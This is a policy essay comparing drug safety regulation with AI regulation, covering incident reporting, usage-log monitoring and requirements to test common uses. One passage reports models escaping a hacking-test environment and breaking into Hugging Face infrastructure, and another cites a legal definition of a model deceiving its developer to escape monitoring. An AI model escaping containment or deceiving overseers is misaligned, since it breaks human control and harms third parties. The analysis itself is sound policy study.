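Information about uses mostly reaches developers by accident. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them and pass relevant findings to the provider, in addition to reporting serious incidents. But the provider may be a software company that did not develop the underlying model, and the duty does not guarantee that the findings reach the model's developer.

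One proposal would require organisations to notify the developer when they adopt a new use. The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 has a version of this for chemicals. A company that buys a chemical may tell its supplier in writing what it uses the chemical for. The supplier must then assess that use or give the health or environmental reasons why it can't support it. A buyer that keeps its use secret generally has to assess the risks itself.

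For AI, the hospital's notice could describe the task, users, setting and stakes of its triage assistant in a few lines. OpenAI would reply with any relevant tests and known failures, or state that it had none. If two hundred hospitals sent similar notices, OpenAI would know that triage was worth testing properly. If one hospital found a dangerous error, OpenAI could warn the others.

Trade secrecy is the most serious objection. A start-up that has found a profitable use would have to describe it to a company that might copy it, and OpenAI already sells its own products to hospitals. An option like the one in the chemicals law would let the start-up keep its use confidential if it did the testing itself. Developers, too, might not want competitors to learn which tasks their models fail at. Confidentiality terms could cover most of these failures, but not those that endanger patients.

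Privacy is easier to protect, because a notice about a kind of use doesn't need to include patients' names or text from their records. Such a notice might also reduce developers' need to inspect conversations to find out what customers are doing. Privacy is harder to protect when something goes wrong, because explaining why the assistant misjudged a patient may require details from that patient's file.

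The duty to notify the developer should apply only to organisations, and only to regular uses in which an error could seriously hurt someone. A large employer may use one assistant for hundreds of tasks, and a developer that received notices about trivial uses, such as writing recipes or party invitations, would soon stop reading them. The hospital would have to send a notice, and so would the employer once it regularly used the assistant to rank CVs. The patient would not have to, so the developer would have to learn about uses like his from its own logs.

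Developers may also object, because knowing about a use could bring them new legal duties or count against them in a lawsuit. The FDA's compromise on intended use would partly address this concern if it covered notices as well as usage logs, though a developer that received two hundred notices and did nothing would have a weaker defence.

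## Detecting harm after release

A developer that knows hospitals use its model for triage still doesn't know whether patients are being harmed. Testing before release can't settle that for AI or drugs. In a drug trial with 3,000 patients, an injury that affects one person in 10,000 will probably not occur. Drug regulators therefore keep collecting and analysing reports of harm for as long as a drug is on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance.

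### How drug regulators hear about harm

In the United States, a report usually starts with a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug has hurt someone. They can send a form to the FDA's MedWatch programme or contact the manufacturer, but they are not required to. Several European countries require doctors to report.

The manufacturer, by contrast, must review every report it receives and decide whether the event was serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, a threat to life, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the label doesn't mention it. When an event is both, the company has 15 calendar days to send the report to the FDA, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible. Sending the report does not count as admitting that it was. Everything else goes into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after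 approval and yearly after that.

The FDA puts the reports into FAERS, a public database that holds tens of millions of them. The EU's counterpart is EudraVigilance, where companies must enter serious reactions within 15 days and other reactions within 90. The World Health Organization's programme pools reports from most of the world in VigiBase.

The EU's Directive 2001/83/EC explicitly requires member states to collect reports of harm from off-label use, meaning use outside the terms of a drug's authorisation, as well as from authorised use. Companies must also give regulators data on how people use their drugs off-label. The American rule has much the same effect because its definition of an adverse event covers any use in medical practice, as well as overdose and abuse. If a patient taking gabapentin for anxiety develops dangerously slow breathing, the manufacturer has to report it, even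 though the company never sold the drug for anxiety.

### Fen-phen

In 1997, case reports revealed harm from a drug combination that the FDA had never approved. The FDA had approved the two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine, separately decades earlier, each for a few weeks' use against obesity. In a 121-person trial published in 1992, people who took both drugs lost more weight than those who took a placebo. Doctors began prescribing the combination, known as "fen-phen", for months or years at a time. Americans filled more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 1996.

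Medical staff in Fargo, North Dakota, and at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota noticed that some women on fen-phen had leaking heart valves. The Mayo doctors collected 24 cases, in women who were 44 years old on average and had taken the drugs for about a year. Under the microscope, their valves resembled those of patients with a rare hormone-producing tumour. Such damage is so unusual in women of that age that 24 cases were hard to attribute to chance.

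The FDA announced the finding on 8 July 1997 and asked doctors to look for more cases. By the end of September it had 144 reports. Reports alone couldn't show how common the damage was, so doctors at five sites scanned the hearts of 291 people who had taken the drugs, most of whom had no symptoms. About 30% had abnormal valves. On 15 September the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and its close relative dexfenfluramine, but phentermine is still on sale.

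The 30% probably overstated the harm, since some people have leaky valves anyway. When researchers pooled the later controlled studies in 2002, they found leaks in about 12% of people who had taken the drugs for more than 90 days and about 6% of people who hadn't taken them.

Fenfluramine had been on the American market for 24 years before anyone connected it with valve damage. Most of the cases came from use beyond the few weeks the label allowed, so a system that ignored off-label use would have missed them. The injury was also unusual enough for doctors to notice. The heart attacks caused by the painkiller Vioxx were not, because many people who take painkillers are at an age when heart attacks are common, and it took randomised trials to reveal them. Harm from AI will often be similarly hard to distinguish from events that are already common. If a hospital sends home a patient with a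 heart attack on a triage assistant's advice, the error will look from the outside like an ordinary human mistake.

### A signal calculation

Nobody can read tens of millions of reports, so regulators use simple statistics to choose which to read. One of the oldest is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a small database holds 10,000 reports, 200 of them about one product, and analysts want to know whether those 200 mention a particular harm unusually often.

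| | Reports naming the harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| All other products | 100 | 9,800 | 1.02% |

The ratio is the first share divided by the second, (20 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,800), or about 9.8. If the product's reports resembled everyone else's, about two of the 200 would name the harm. Many analysts still use a rule of thumb that British drug regulators proposed in 2001. They treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases and a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, gives at least 4. Here the test gives about 133, so an analyst would read those 20 reports.

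The ratio doesn't measure how often the harm happens, because the database doesn't record how many people took the product. Twenty cases among 2,000 users would be alarming, but twenty among two million might be tolerable for a useful drug. The ratio can also change even if the harm is just as common as before. If another 800 people reported nausea from the same product, the 20 cases would be 2% of its reports instead of 10%, and the ratio would fall to 1.96, just under the threshold.

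A high ratio doesn't establish a cause either. People who take sleeping pills have more car accidents partly because they slept badly. Publicity also prompts reports, so news coverage alone can produce a signal for a drug. After finding a signal, regulators read the individual cases, look for a plausible mechanism, and often ask for a proper study.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. At that rate, the 20 reports would represent more than 300 cases. This estimate is rough, because the share varied widely between studies and doctors are more likely to report dramatic injuries and reactions to new drugs. Under-reporting distorts the ratio less than it would distort a rate, because the shares stay the same if people under-report every product and every harm equally.

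### Who must report harm from AI

AI law has no general duty like the drug manufacturer's. A handful of rules oblige certain companies to report certain harms, mostly grave ones.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national authority | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
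| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of one of the most powerful models, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to a new state office | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

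According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about this.

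Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system probably caused it or, after a death, as soon as it suspects this. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems. The rules that make a hiring or triage system high-risk don't start until December 2027, so the article probably has no practical effect before then. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the article, published in September, does not cover Article 55.

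Article 55 already applies but does not specify how many days developers have to report an incident. The Code of Practice does. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, signatories have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. A reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk.

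The American laws have a much higher threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it has been in force since January. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are cases of death or bodily injury, one because someone stole or tampered with a model's parameters and the other because its developer lost control of it. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. A developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within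 24 hours.

New York copied California's definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72-hour reporting period when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The law firm Davis Polk puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar law in Illinois.

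### How the definition fared in 2026

The European definition had its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when they escaped from the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

Lawyers disagree about whether the attack had to be reported. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious damage to property, so it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack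 reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

A developer risks less by reporting a doubtful case because the Code states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks the drafters wrote that line because companies would otherwise argue that unclear cases fell below the threshold. The line hasn't always led companies to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI sent no formal report about a later incident known as RubyGems. The Commission has since had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

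California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that this was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener before signing this one.

### The hospital's death and the patient's seizure

Suppose the hospital's triage assistant rates a man with chest pain as not urgent, the nurse agrees, and he dies of a heart attack in the waiting room. His death would be a serious incident, since "indirectly" covers harm from a suggestion that a nurse accepted. Once the high-risk rules take effect, the hospital, as the system's provider, would have ten days to report the death to the national authority.

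That could change if the assistant is also a medical device, as software that guides treatment often is. Article 73 then covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device makers already report injuries under the EU's device regulation. But that regulation exempts hospitals from most of its requirements for devices they make and use only themselves, apparently including incident reporting. The hospital might then not have to report the death under either law, though national patient safety rules may still require a report.

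OpenAI would probably have to report the same death under Article 55, if it found out. The Code requires developers to give customers a way to report incidents, but the hospital has no clear duty to use it. In California and New York, a single death from a bad triage rating isn't reportable, because nobody lost control of the model. Sixty deaths from the same flaw in sixty hospitals wouldn't be reportable either, because they wouldn't have happened in a single incident.

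Suppose a patient at home follows a schedule from OpenAI's chat assistant for coming off diazepam, a sedative, but goes too fast and has a seizure. Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply, since planning a withdrawal isn't a high-risk use. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, OpenAI would have 15 days to report serious harm to his health, but only if someone told it. The doctor who treats him may report the seizure to the drug regulator as a withdrawal reaction, but the report wouldn't mention the assistant unless the doctor had asked how he planned the withdrawal.

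| What happens | Article 73, once it applies | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A triage patient dies after a wrong rating | The hospital reports, unless the assistant is a medical device | OpenAI reports, if it finds out | No report |
| The nurse spots a dangerous rating and overrules it | No report | No report | No report |
| The man at home has a seizure | No report | OpenAI reports, if it finds out | No report |
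| He has three weeks of panic and insomnia instead | No report | Probably no report | No report |

The cases in the two rows where nobody has to report anything may teach the most about a use. A nurse who overrules the assistant ten times in a month has found a fault before it killed anyone. Hennis observes that the AI Act never mentions such near misses, while the Code mentions them three times, as something developers must consider when they reassess their risks. But signatories don't have to report near misses to anyone, and only the hospital would know about the nurse's.

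Harm to job applicants is even harder to detect. If an employer's system ranked people lower for having foreign names, the breach of their rights could count as a serious incident under Article 73. But someone would have to compare hundreds of rankings to notice the bias, and neither the rejected applicants nor the recruiter would have any reason to do that.

### Voluntary channels

Several organisations record AI harms that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit has run since 2020, holds more than a thousand incidents. Anyone can submit one, usually with a link to a news article, and volunteer editors decide whether to accept it and whether it belongs with an earlier case. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that finds incidents by searching the news automatically.

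Databases built from news reports have an extreme publicity bias. Journalists cover a faked video of a president or a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian, but rarely a man who had a bad month coming off diazepam. Hospital staff may never recognize a missed heart attack as an AI incident. These databases can show that a kind of harm is possible, but they are a poor basis for comparing how often different harms happen.

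The OECD has also tried to standardise what a report contains. Its 2025 reporting framework lists 29 items, seven of them mandatory, and the European Commission has sought to align its own reports with the framework. If authorities in different countries asked the same questions, they could at least combine the answers.

California also lets both the public and developers report critical safety incidents confidentially, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The patient could submit a report, but his seizure wouldn't qualify as a critical safety incident.

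Other proposals concern flaws that haven't hurt anyone yet. In 2025 Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and other researchers suggested that outsiders who find a flaw in a general-purpose model should submit a standard report, much as security researchers report software vulnerabilities. Developers would promise not to sue or ban people who followed the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. The hospital could use the centre to report that the assistant underrates chest pain in women before any woman died as a result. The centre would need a way to rank reports, because users could send it thousands of bad answers a day.

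### Looking for harm in usage logs

Developers could also look for harm in their usage logs. Reading the conversations one by one would be slow and intrusive, so developers use software to summarise them. Anthropic described its system, Clio, in December 2024. A model extracts a few features of each conversation, such as its subject, and software groups similar conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio drops groups with too few users to avoid identifying individuals. In a test on invented conversations whose subjects Anthropic knew, Clio recovered the mix of subjects with about 94% accuracy.

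With such a system, OpenAI could learn that thousands of people ask how to come off sedatives, and which ones get a schedule without being asked about their dose. The system can also count users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Drug regulators seldom get both the number of cases and the total number of users from the same source. But OpenAI was counting warning signs in text, and it did not know what happened to these people or whether ChatGPT had made anything better or worse.

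Detecting injuries this way is harder. The patient might come back two days after his seizure and write that he is in hospital. To connect that with the schedule, the software would have to follow one person's health conversations over time, which a system like Clio avoids for privacy reasons. People badly hurt by an answer may also never come back, so the worst cases would be missing from the logs.

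Searching for rare harms also produces many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 describes a real injury from earlier advice, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations it would flag 90 real injuries and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A person or a stronger model would then have to read the flagged conversations, in which people describe their illnesses.

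A developer's logs are less useful for detecting harm at the hospital, because they contain the text the hospital sends but not the outcomes. They are no use for open-weight models that run on someone else's computers, because the developer doesn't receive any logs from them.

### What an AI report would need to contain

California's form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and New York's asks for the same information. That may be enough to alert an official to a disaster, but not for the signal calculation, because the law doesn't require a report to identify the model's version or what someone was using it for.

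If a report form records only a product's name, reports about an older version can mask harm from a new one. Suppose the product in the earlier example is a new version of a chat assistant, with 20 reports of harm out of 200, and an older version with the same name has 18 out of 1,800, which is no worse than average. Together they have 38 out of 2,000, or 1.9%, while the remaining products have 82 out of 8,000, or about 1%. The ratio drops from 9.8 to 1.9, and analysts using the British rule would not flag the new version.

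The patient probably doesn't know the model version, but OpenAI could attach it automatically if the assistant had a button for reporting harm, separate from the thumbs-down for answers people dislike. The button could also attach the conversation if the user agreed. The hospital should report both the version and the instructions it gave the model, since both can change the answers.

The report form has to record what the person was using the assistant for, because people who ask about coming off sedatives will report more seizures than people who ask for recipes, whatever the assistant tells them. Comparing all reports about one assistant with all reports about another would mostly show which had more users on sedatives. Analysts should instead compare reports about sedative withdrawal on one model with reports about the same use on other models, which requires standard names for uses.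 Drug regulators have standard names for injuries in a medical dictionary called MedDRA, but there is no agreed list of the things people do with a chat assistant.

Dividing the number of reported harms by the number of users would give a rate. If 40,000 people had asked the assistant for a withdrawal schedule and 20 reported a seizure, the rate would be at least one in 2,000, and could be many times higher because of under-reporting. Some of those people would also have had a seizure on a doctor's schedule, so the rate means little unless it is compared with the rate among people following one. Only the developer can count the users. It might prefer not to publish the number, but it could give it to a regulator in confidence, as drug makers do with their sales figures.

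Outsiders would also need access to the reports. Independent researchers find many signs of drug harm because FAERS is public. California's reports are exempt from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary from 2027, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's reports will also be exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for reports of a stolen model or a new way to build a weapon, but much less for a report of a bad withdrawal schedule, where removing the patient's name would protect nearly everything that needs protection.

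The hospital can count the assistant's misses in its own records instead of depending on reports. But a small hospital might see only thirty heart attacks in a year, and it could learn almost nothing from a single miss. Forty such hospitals together would see 1,200 heart attacks a year.

The FDA's Sentinel system pools evidence about drugs by sending the same query to insurers and health systems, which run it on their own records and return only the totals. Hospitals that use the same model for triage could pool evidence about it this way, without sharing patients' files. They would need to agree on what counts as a miss and be willing to tell each other how many they had.

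## Who must test a use that has become common

Reports of harm can reveal that a popular use is dangerous, but it takes a trial to show whether the use works. A company that already has the off-label sales has little reason to pay for one, as the case of trazodone showed.

Bexis (2026), in *Off-Label Notes*, gives methotrexate as an example. For over twenty years, doctors have regarded this old generic drug as the safest first treatment for juvenile dermatomyositis, a potentially crippling immune disease that affects about three children in a million. The label still doesn't mention the disease. Too few children have it for a trial to pay for itself, and generic manufacturers aren't equipped to run one.

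### Rewards and duties to study drugs in children

Before 1997, more than 80% of approved drugs had no information specific to children on their labels, according to the FDA. That year Congress began offering companies six more months without generic competition if they study a drug in children at the FDA's written request, whether or not the drug turns out to work. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act renewed the offer in 2002.

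A 1998 FDA rule required companies to study a new drug in children if a "substantial number" of children were likely to use it or if it might be a meaningful improvement for them. A federal court struck the rule down in 2002 because the agency had exceeded its powers, but Congress restored the requirement a year later in the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA).

The FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) counts 1,313 resulting changes to drug labels between 1998 and 2024.

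| What led to the study | Label changes |
|---|---|
| PREA | 838 |
| The six-month reward | 261 |
| PREA and the reward together | 132 |
| The 1998 rule | 48 |
| Public funding for older drugs | 34 |

There are fewer drugs than label changes, because one drug's label may change several times. FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* also explains that some changes advise against giving the drug to certain children. Such changes may be the most useful, since doctors might otherwise have kept prescribing the drug to those children.

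Dionna Green, who directs the FDA's Office of Pediatric Therapeutics, concluded at the agency's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025) that the duty drives research in children far more than the reward does. The table supports her, but PREA covers only the conditions for which the FDA approves a drug. If doctors start giving an epilepsy drug to anxious children, the FDA can't use PREA to demand a trial for anxiety. It can request one under the reward scheme, but the company can decline. The reward is worth a lot for a best-selling drug but nothing for trazodone, which has no protection from generic competition left to extend.

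For older drugs, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for studies itself. Anjali Deshmukh, speaking for the American Academy of Pediatrics at the same meeting, said that the programme's budget had stayed at $25 million a year and that inflation had halved its value by 2022. The NIH can afford small studies of safety and dosage, but not the large trials that show whether a drug works.

Companies also often finish required studies late. The FDA commonly lets them postpone the children's studies until after it has approved the drug for adults, when it has lost its strongest leverage. Deshmukh's team examined the letters the FDA sent to companies that missed PREA deadlines between 2015 and 2023. Nearly half of the required studies were still delayed, and nine companies had never replied. Congress has since strengthened enforcement with a bill that, according to *Give Kids a Chance*, a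 summary by the Michigan trade group MichBio, authorises action against companies that miss their obligations without showing due diligence.

Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to require studies after approval when it suspects that a drug carries a serious risk. This power is mainly about safety, so it rarely helps show that an off-label use works. Follow-through has been poor here too. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments five years later.

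### Updating old labels without a new trial

Sometimes evidence for an off-label use already exists, but nobody has asked the FDA to add the use to the label. In May 2026 the agency published *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information* (2026), which invites the public to suggest approved drugs whose makers seem to have no commercial interest in a new use. The agency favours uses that have compelling evidence, involve the same form of the drug and have a similar safety record. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *FDA Extends Comment Period, Announces Public Workshop on Drug Repurposing* (2026), the FDA later gave people 30 more days to respond and announced a workshop.

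The FDA has done this before on a small scale. Its cancer staff reviewed published research and worked with manufacturers to update the labels of three older cancer drugs. It also approved leucovorin for a rare genetic disorder that keeps folate out of the brain, relying on published case reports and on knowledge of how the drug works. A 2020 law lets the agency require generic manufacturers to add a widely accepted use to the label if the original brand's approval has ended for reasons other than safety or effectiveness. Bexis thinks that law could cover methotrexate.

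This is cheap and sensible, but it works only where researchers have already done the studies. Trazodone for insomnia probably wouldn't qualify, because experts disagree about the existing evidence. The FDA also asked for promising uses that still need trials, but its request offers no money for the trials. It also asked how to collect data on unapproved uses, so after decades of off-label prescribing, the agency is still looking for a good way to find out which uses are common.

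AI developers can often tell from their logs when a use has become common, but like drug companies, they have little incentive to test a use that already brings in customers. Several groups have proposed ways to get someone to test such uses.

### Approval before sale

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts to identify what AI regulation could borrow from the FDA. The institute, a British research body, considers general-purpose models at least as complex as the riskiest class of medical devices, and more novel. It wants developers to undergo outside audits and get a regulator's approval before releasing such a model. In high-risk areas, a company that builds a product on the model would need a second approval. Existing agencies would approve sets of uses according to their risk, so a medicines regulator might decide whether a chat assistant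 may plan drug withdrawal. Industry fees would help pay for this.

The institute admits that the cost could favour large companies, and that regulators might come to depend on the industry's own experts. It also points out that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, whereas a general-purpose model has no such context.

In 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a related case for requiring approval before AI products are sold. American regulators mostly act after AI has hurt someone, often because a journalist or whistleblower exposed the problem. Approval would make companies prove that their products are safe and that they work. Companies' own testing is often "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and this doesn't show whether a product does its job. But AI Now thinks approval suits a finished application better than the model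 underlying it, because nobody knows the full range of the model's uses.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and his co-author Carson Ezell are more cautious. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to refuse approval. The two parts reinforce each other, because a company that needs approval for its next product has a reason to test properly and stay on good terms with the regulator.

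Carpenter and Ezell also list the conditions that make this possible for drugs. The regulator knows which molecule it is judging and which company makes it. Toxicologists know many of the likely injuries, such as liver damage, and can measure how often they occur. It is hard to run a large trial or sell a new medicine unnoticed. AI currently meets few of these conditions. Other companies can retrain a model or wrap it in new software, so it is unclear when it has become a new product, and no one can estimate the probability of some of the worst dangers.

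They leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to block a drug before sale, and Congress didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Lighter rules for AI might build up the same kind of knowledge that drug regulators gained in those decades.

Their objections apply mainly to approving whole models for catastrophic risks. A single known use meets more of their conditions. For example, the danger of coming off a sedative too fast is well understood, and a pharmacist can judge whether a tapering schedule is safe. Requiring approval for every use would still ban too many harmless ones, so it is better to ask which uses should require a test.

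### Regulating the company's planning, or regulating the use

Coglianese and Crum propose that regulators check how companies manage risk, because a fixed test works only when the regulator can specify the problem in advance. They imagine a restaurant that uses a model to take orders, which seems harmless until customers start asking it about life-threatening allergies. A test of order-taking wouldn't have covered those questions. Companies can also learn to score well on a test without making the product much safer.

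Coglianese and Crum therefore favour "management-based regulation", which regulators already use in areas such as food safety. Each developer would have to write a plan for finding and reducing risks, follow it, keep records and update the plan as it learned more. Government or private auditors would check the work. The regulator wouldn't need to know all the uses, because the developer would have to look for them. But they accept that fixed standards could work for a model in one narrow role, such as giving medical advice.

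Under this approach, a company can follow a careful plan and still miss something important. OpenAI's release process in April 2025 was thorough, but it didn't measure whether the new version of ChatGPT gave people bad personal advice. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI followed the process and still not noticed the gap.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) propose regulating uses and their consequences. Software built to screen tenants does one job with known inputs, and others can check its results by repeating the test. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, and a customer's instructions can change how it performs. Rules for the model itself therefore end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

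Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on technical features, such as the computing power used in training, only if rules about uses were impractical, the danger was severe and the benefits outweighed the costs. Companies can avoid technical rules by redesigning their products. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that alter plants' genes at random. Wang and colleagues suggest that the resulting crops may be just as risky as genetically modified ones.

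This fits the hospital and the recruiter's employer well, because each organisation chose the use and can be held accountable for it. It fits the patient badly, because the only organisation involved in his case is the developer, which never chose the use. A rule that covers his case has to give the developer a duty relating to a particular use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties for models and for uses, but neither set covers the patient. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", meaning dangers that come from the models' most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. Signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess four of these risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

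Signatories must also consider other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, which could arguably include dangerous medical advice to thousands of people. But a bad withdrawal schedule results from a model's mistakes, not from its most advanced capabilities. OpenAI therefore has no clear duty to find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra can plan a safe withdrawal from diazepam, though it must find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

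Once the high-risk rules start, the hospital will have to test its triage assistant for the assistant's intended purpose. That duty will not cover an unlisted use such as sedative withdrawal, no matter how many people adopt it.

When the Commission decides whether a model counts as one of the most powerful under the Act, it can consider how many people use the model, and it presumes a wide reach at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Wide use can therefore add to a developer's duties for the model as a whole, but nothing in the Act makes the developer test a particular use because it has become popular.

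### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has tried giving permission for one use at a time. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI made by the company Nolla Health can issue a first prescription for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the conditions. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

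The pilot has phases like a drug trial, but it involves real patients from the start, with a doctor to catch mistakes. The company must show that its system works before the doctors step back. The state also limited the harm from an error by choosing acne and excluding pills.

A test on 500 patients still cannot rule out rare errors. Suppose the physicians found no dangerous prescriptions among all 500. If the true rate were 0.6%, the chance of that result would be 0.994 to the power of 500, or about 5%. So the result would be good evidence that the rate was below about 0.6%, but not that it was below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about three divided by the number of cases.

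That is probably good enough for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for sedatives, because an error could cause a seizure. A state also can't run a separate pilot for everything people ask a chat assistant. Nolla applied for permission to do one thing, but people ask ChatGPT about pills without applying for permission.

### A rule triggered by the number of users

One way to choose which uses to test is to wait until they become common. Once more than a set number of people relied on a model for a particular use in a year, the developer would have to test that use. The rule would apply only in fields where mistakes can seriously hurt people, such as medicine, credit and hiring.

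The FDA's 1998 rule is a precedent. *Substantial Number of Pediatric Patients*, an archived FDA slide, defines a substantial number as 50,000 children with the disease that the drug treats. The agency estimated this number from how often physicians mentioned the disease, and could change the threshold after consulting an advisory committee. It also used a threshold of 50,000 mentions of prescriptions for children a year to draw up a list of drugs that needed more study, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Draft Sets 50,000 Pediatric Rx Mentions/Year Threshold For Research List*.

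Suppose a regulator set the threshold for required testing at 50,000 users a year for medical uses of AI, and counted planning how to come off a prescribed sedative as one use. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in 2025 had asked for such a plan over a year, 70,000 people would have done so, and OpenAI would have had to test the use.

OpenAI would do the first count with its software for sorting conversations. The regulator would have to define the use, because a company could otherwise count diazepam, lorazepam and every other sedative separately and stay under the threshold for each. The regulator would also have to add up the figures from different companies. If 30,000 people asked ChatGPT, 25,000 asked Claude and 15,000 asked Gemini, no company would pass 50,000 alone, but the combined count would be 70,000.

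The developer could begin by testing the assistant on simulated patients whose dose, other medicines and length of treatment varied, and who mentioned these only if asked. Pharmacists would judge whether each schedule was safe. By the rule of thumb above, 300 conversations without a dangerous answer would suggest a rate below 1%, which could still mean as many as 700 dangerous schedules a year among 70,000 people. With 3,000 such conversations, the limit would fall to about 0.1%, or 70 people. If two pharmacists each spent ten minutes on every conversation, the review would take 1,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $100,000, far less than a typical drug trial.

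Testing with simulated patients isn't enough, as the Oxford study of people consulting chatbots showed. But it would be unethical to let volunteers follow an untested schedule for stopping a sedative on their own. Researchers could recruit people whose doctors were already planning to take them off one. The patient would ask the assistant for a schedule, and the doctor would approve or correct it before the patient began, as in the first stage of Utah's pilot. The developer would have to publish the result even if it was bad, as American drug labels must describe studies in children whatever the outcome.

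The developer should pay for tests of its own model, as drug companies do under PREA. Companies could share the cost of writing the cases and recruiting patients. An independent group should run the test, and a medicines regulator should judge the results, since it knows more about sedatives than an AI regulator would.

PREA's record suggests that the rule also needs a deadline with a real consequence. A developer might get twelve months to test the assistant's schedules, during which the assistant could keep answering but would have to tell people that its schedules were untested. If the developer missed the deadline, the assistant would have to stop giving schedules and send people to a doctor or pharmacist, while still warning them not to stop their medication suddenly.

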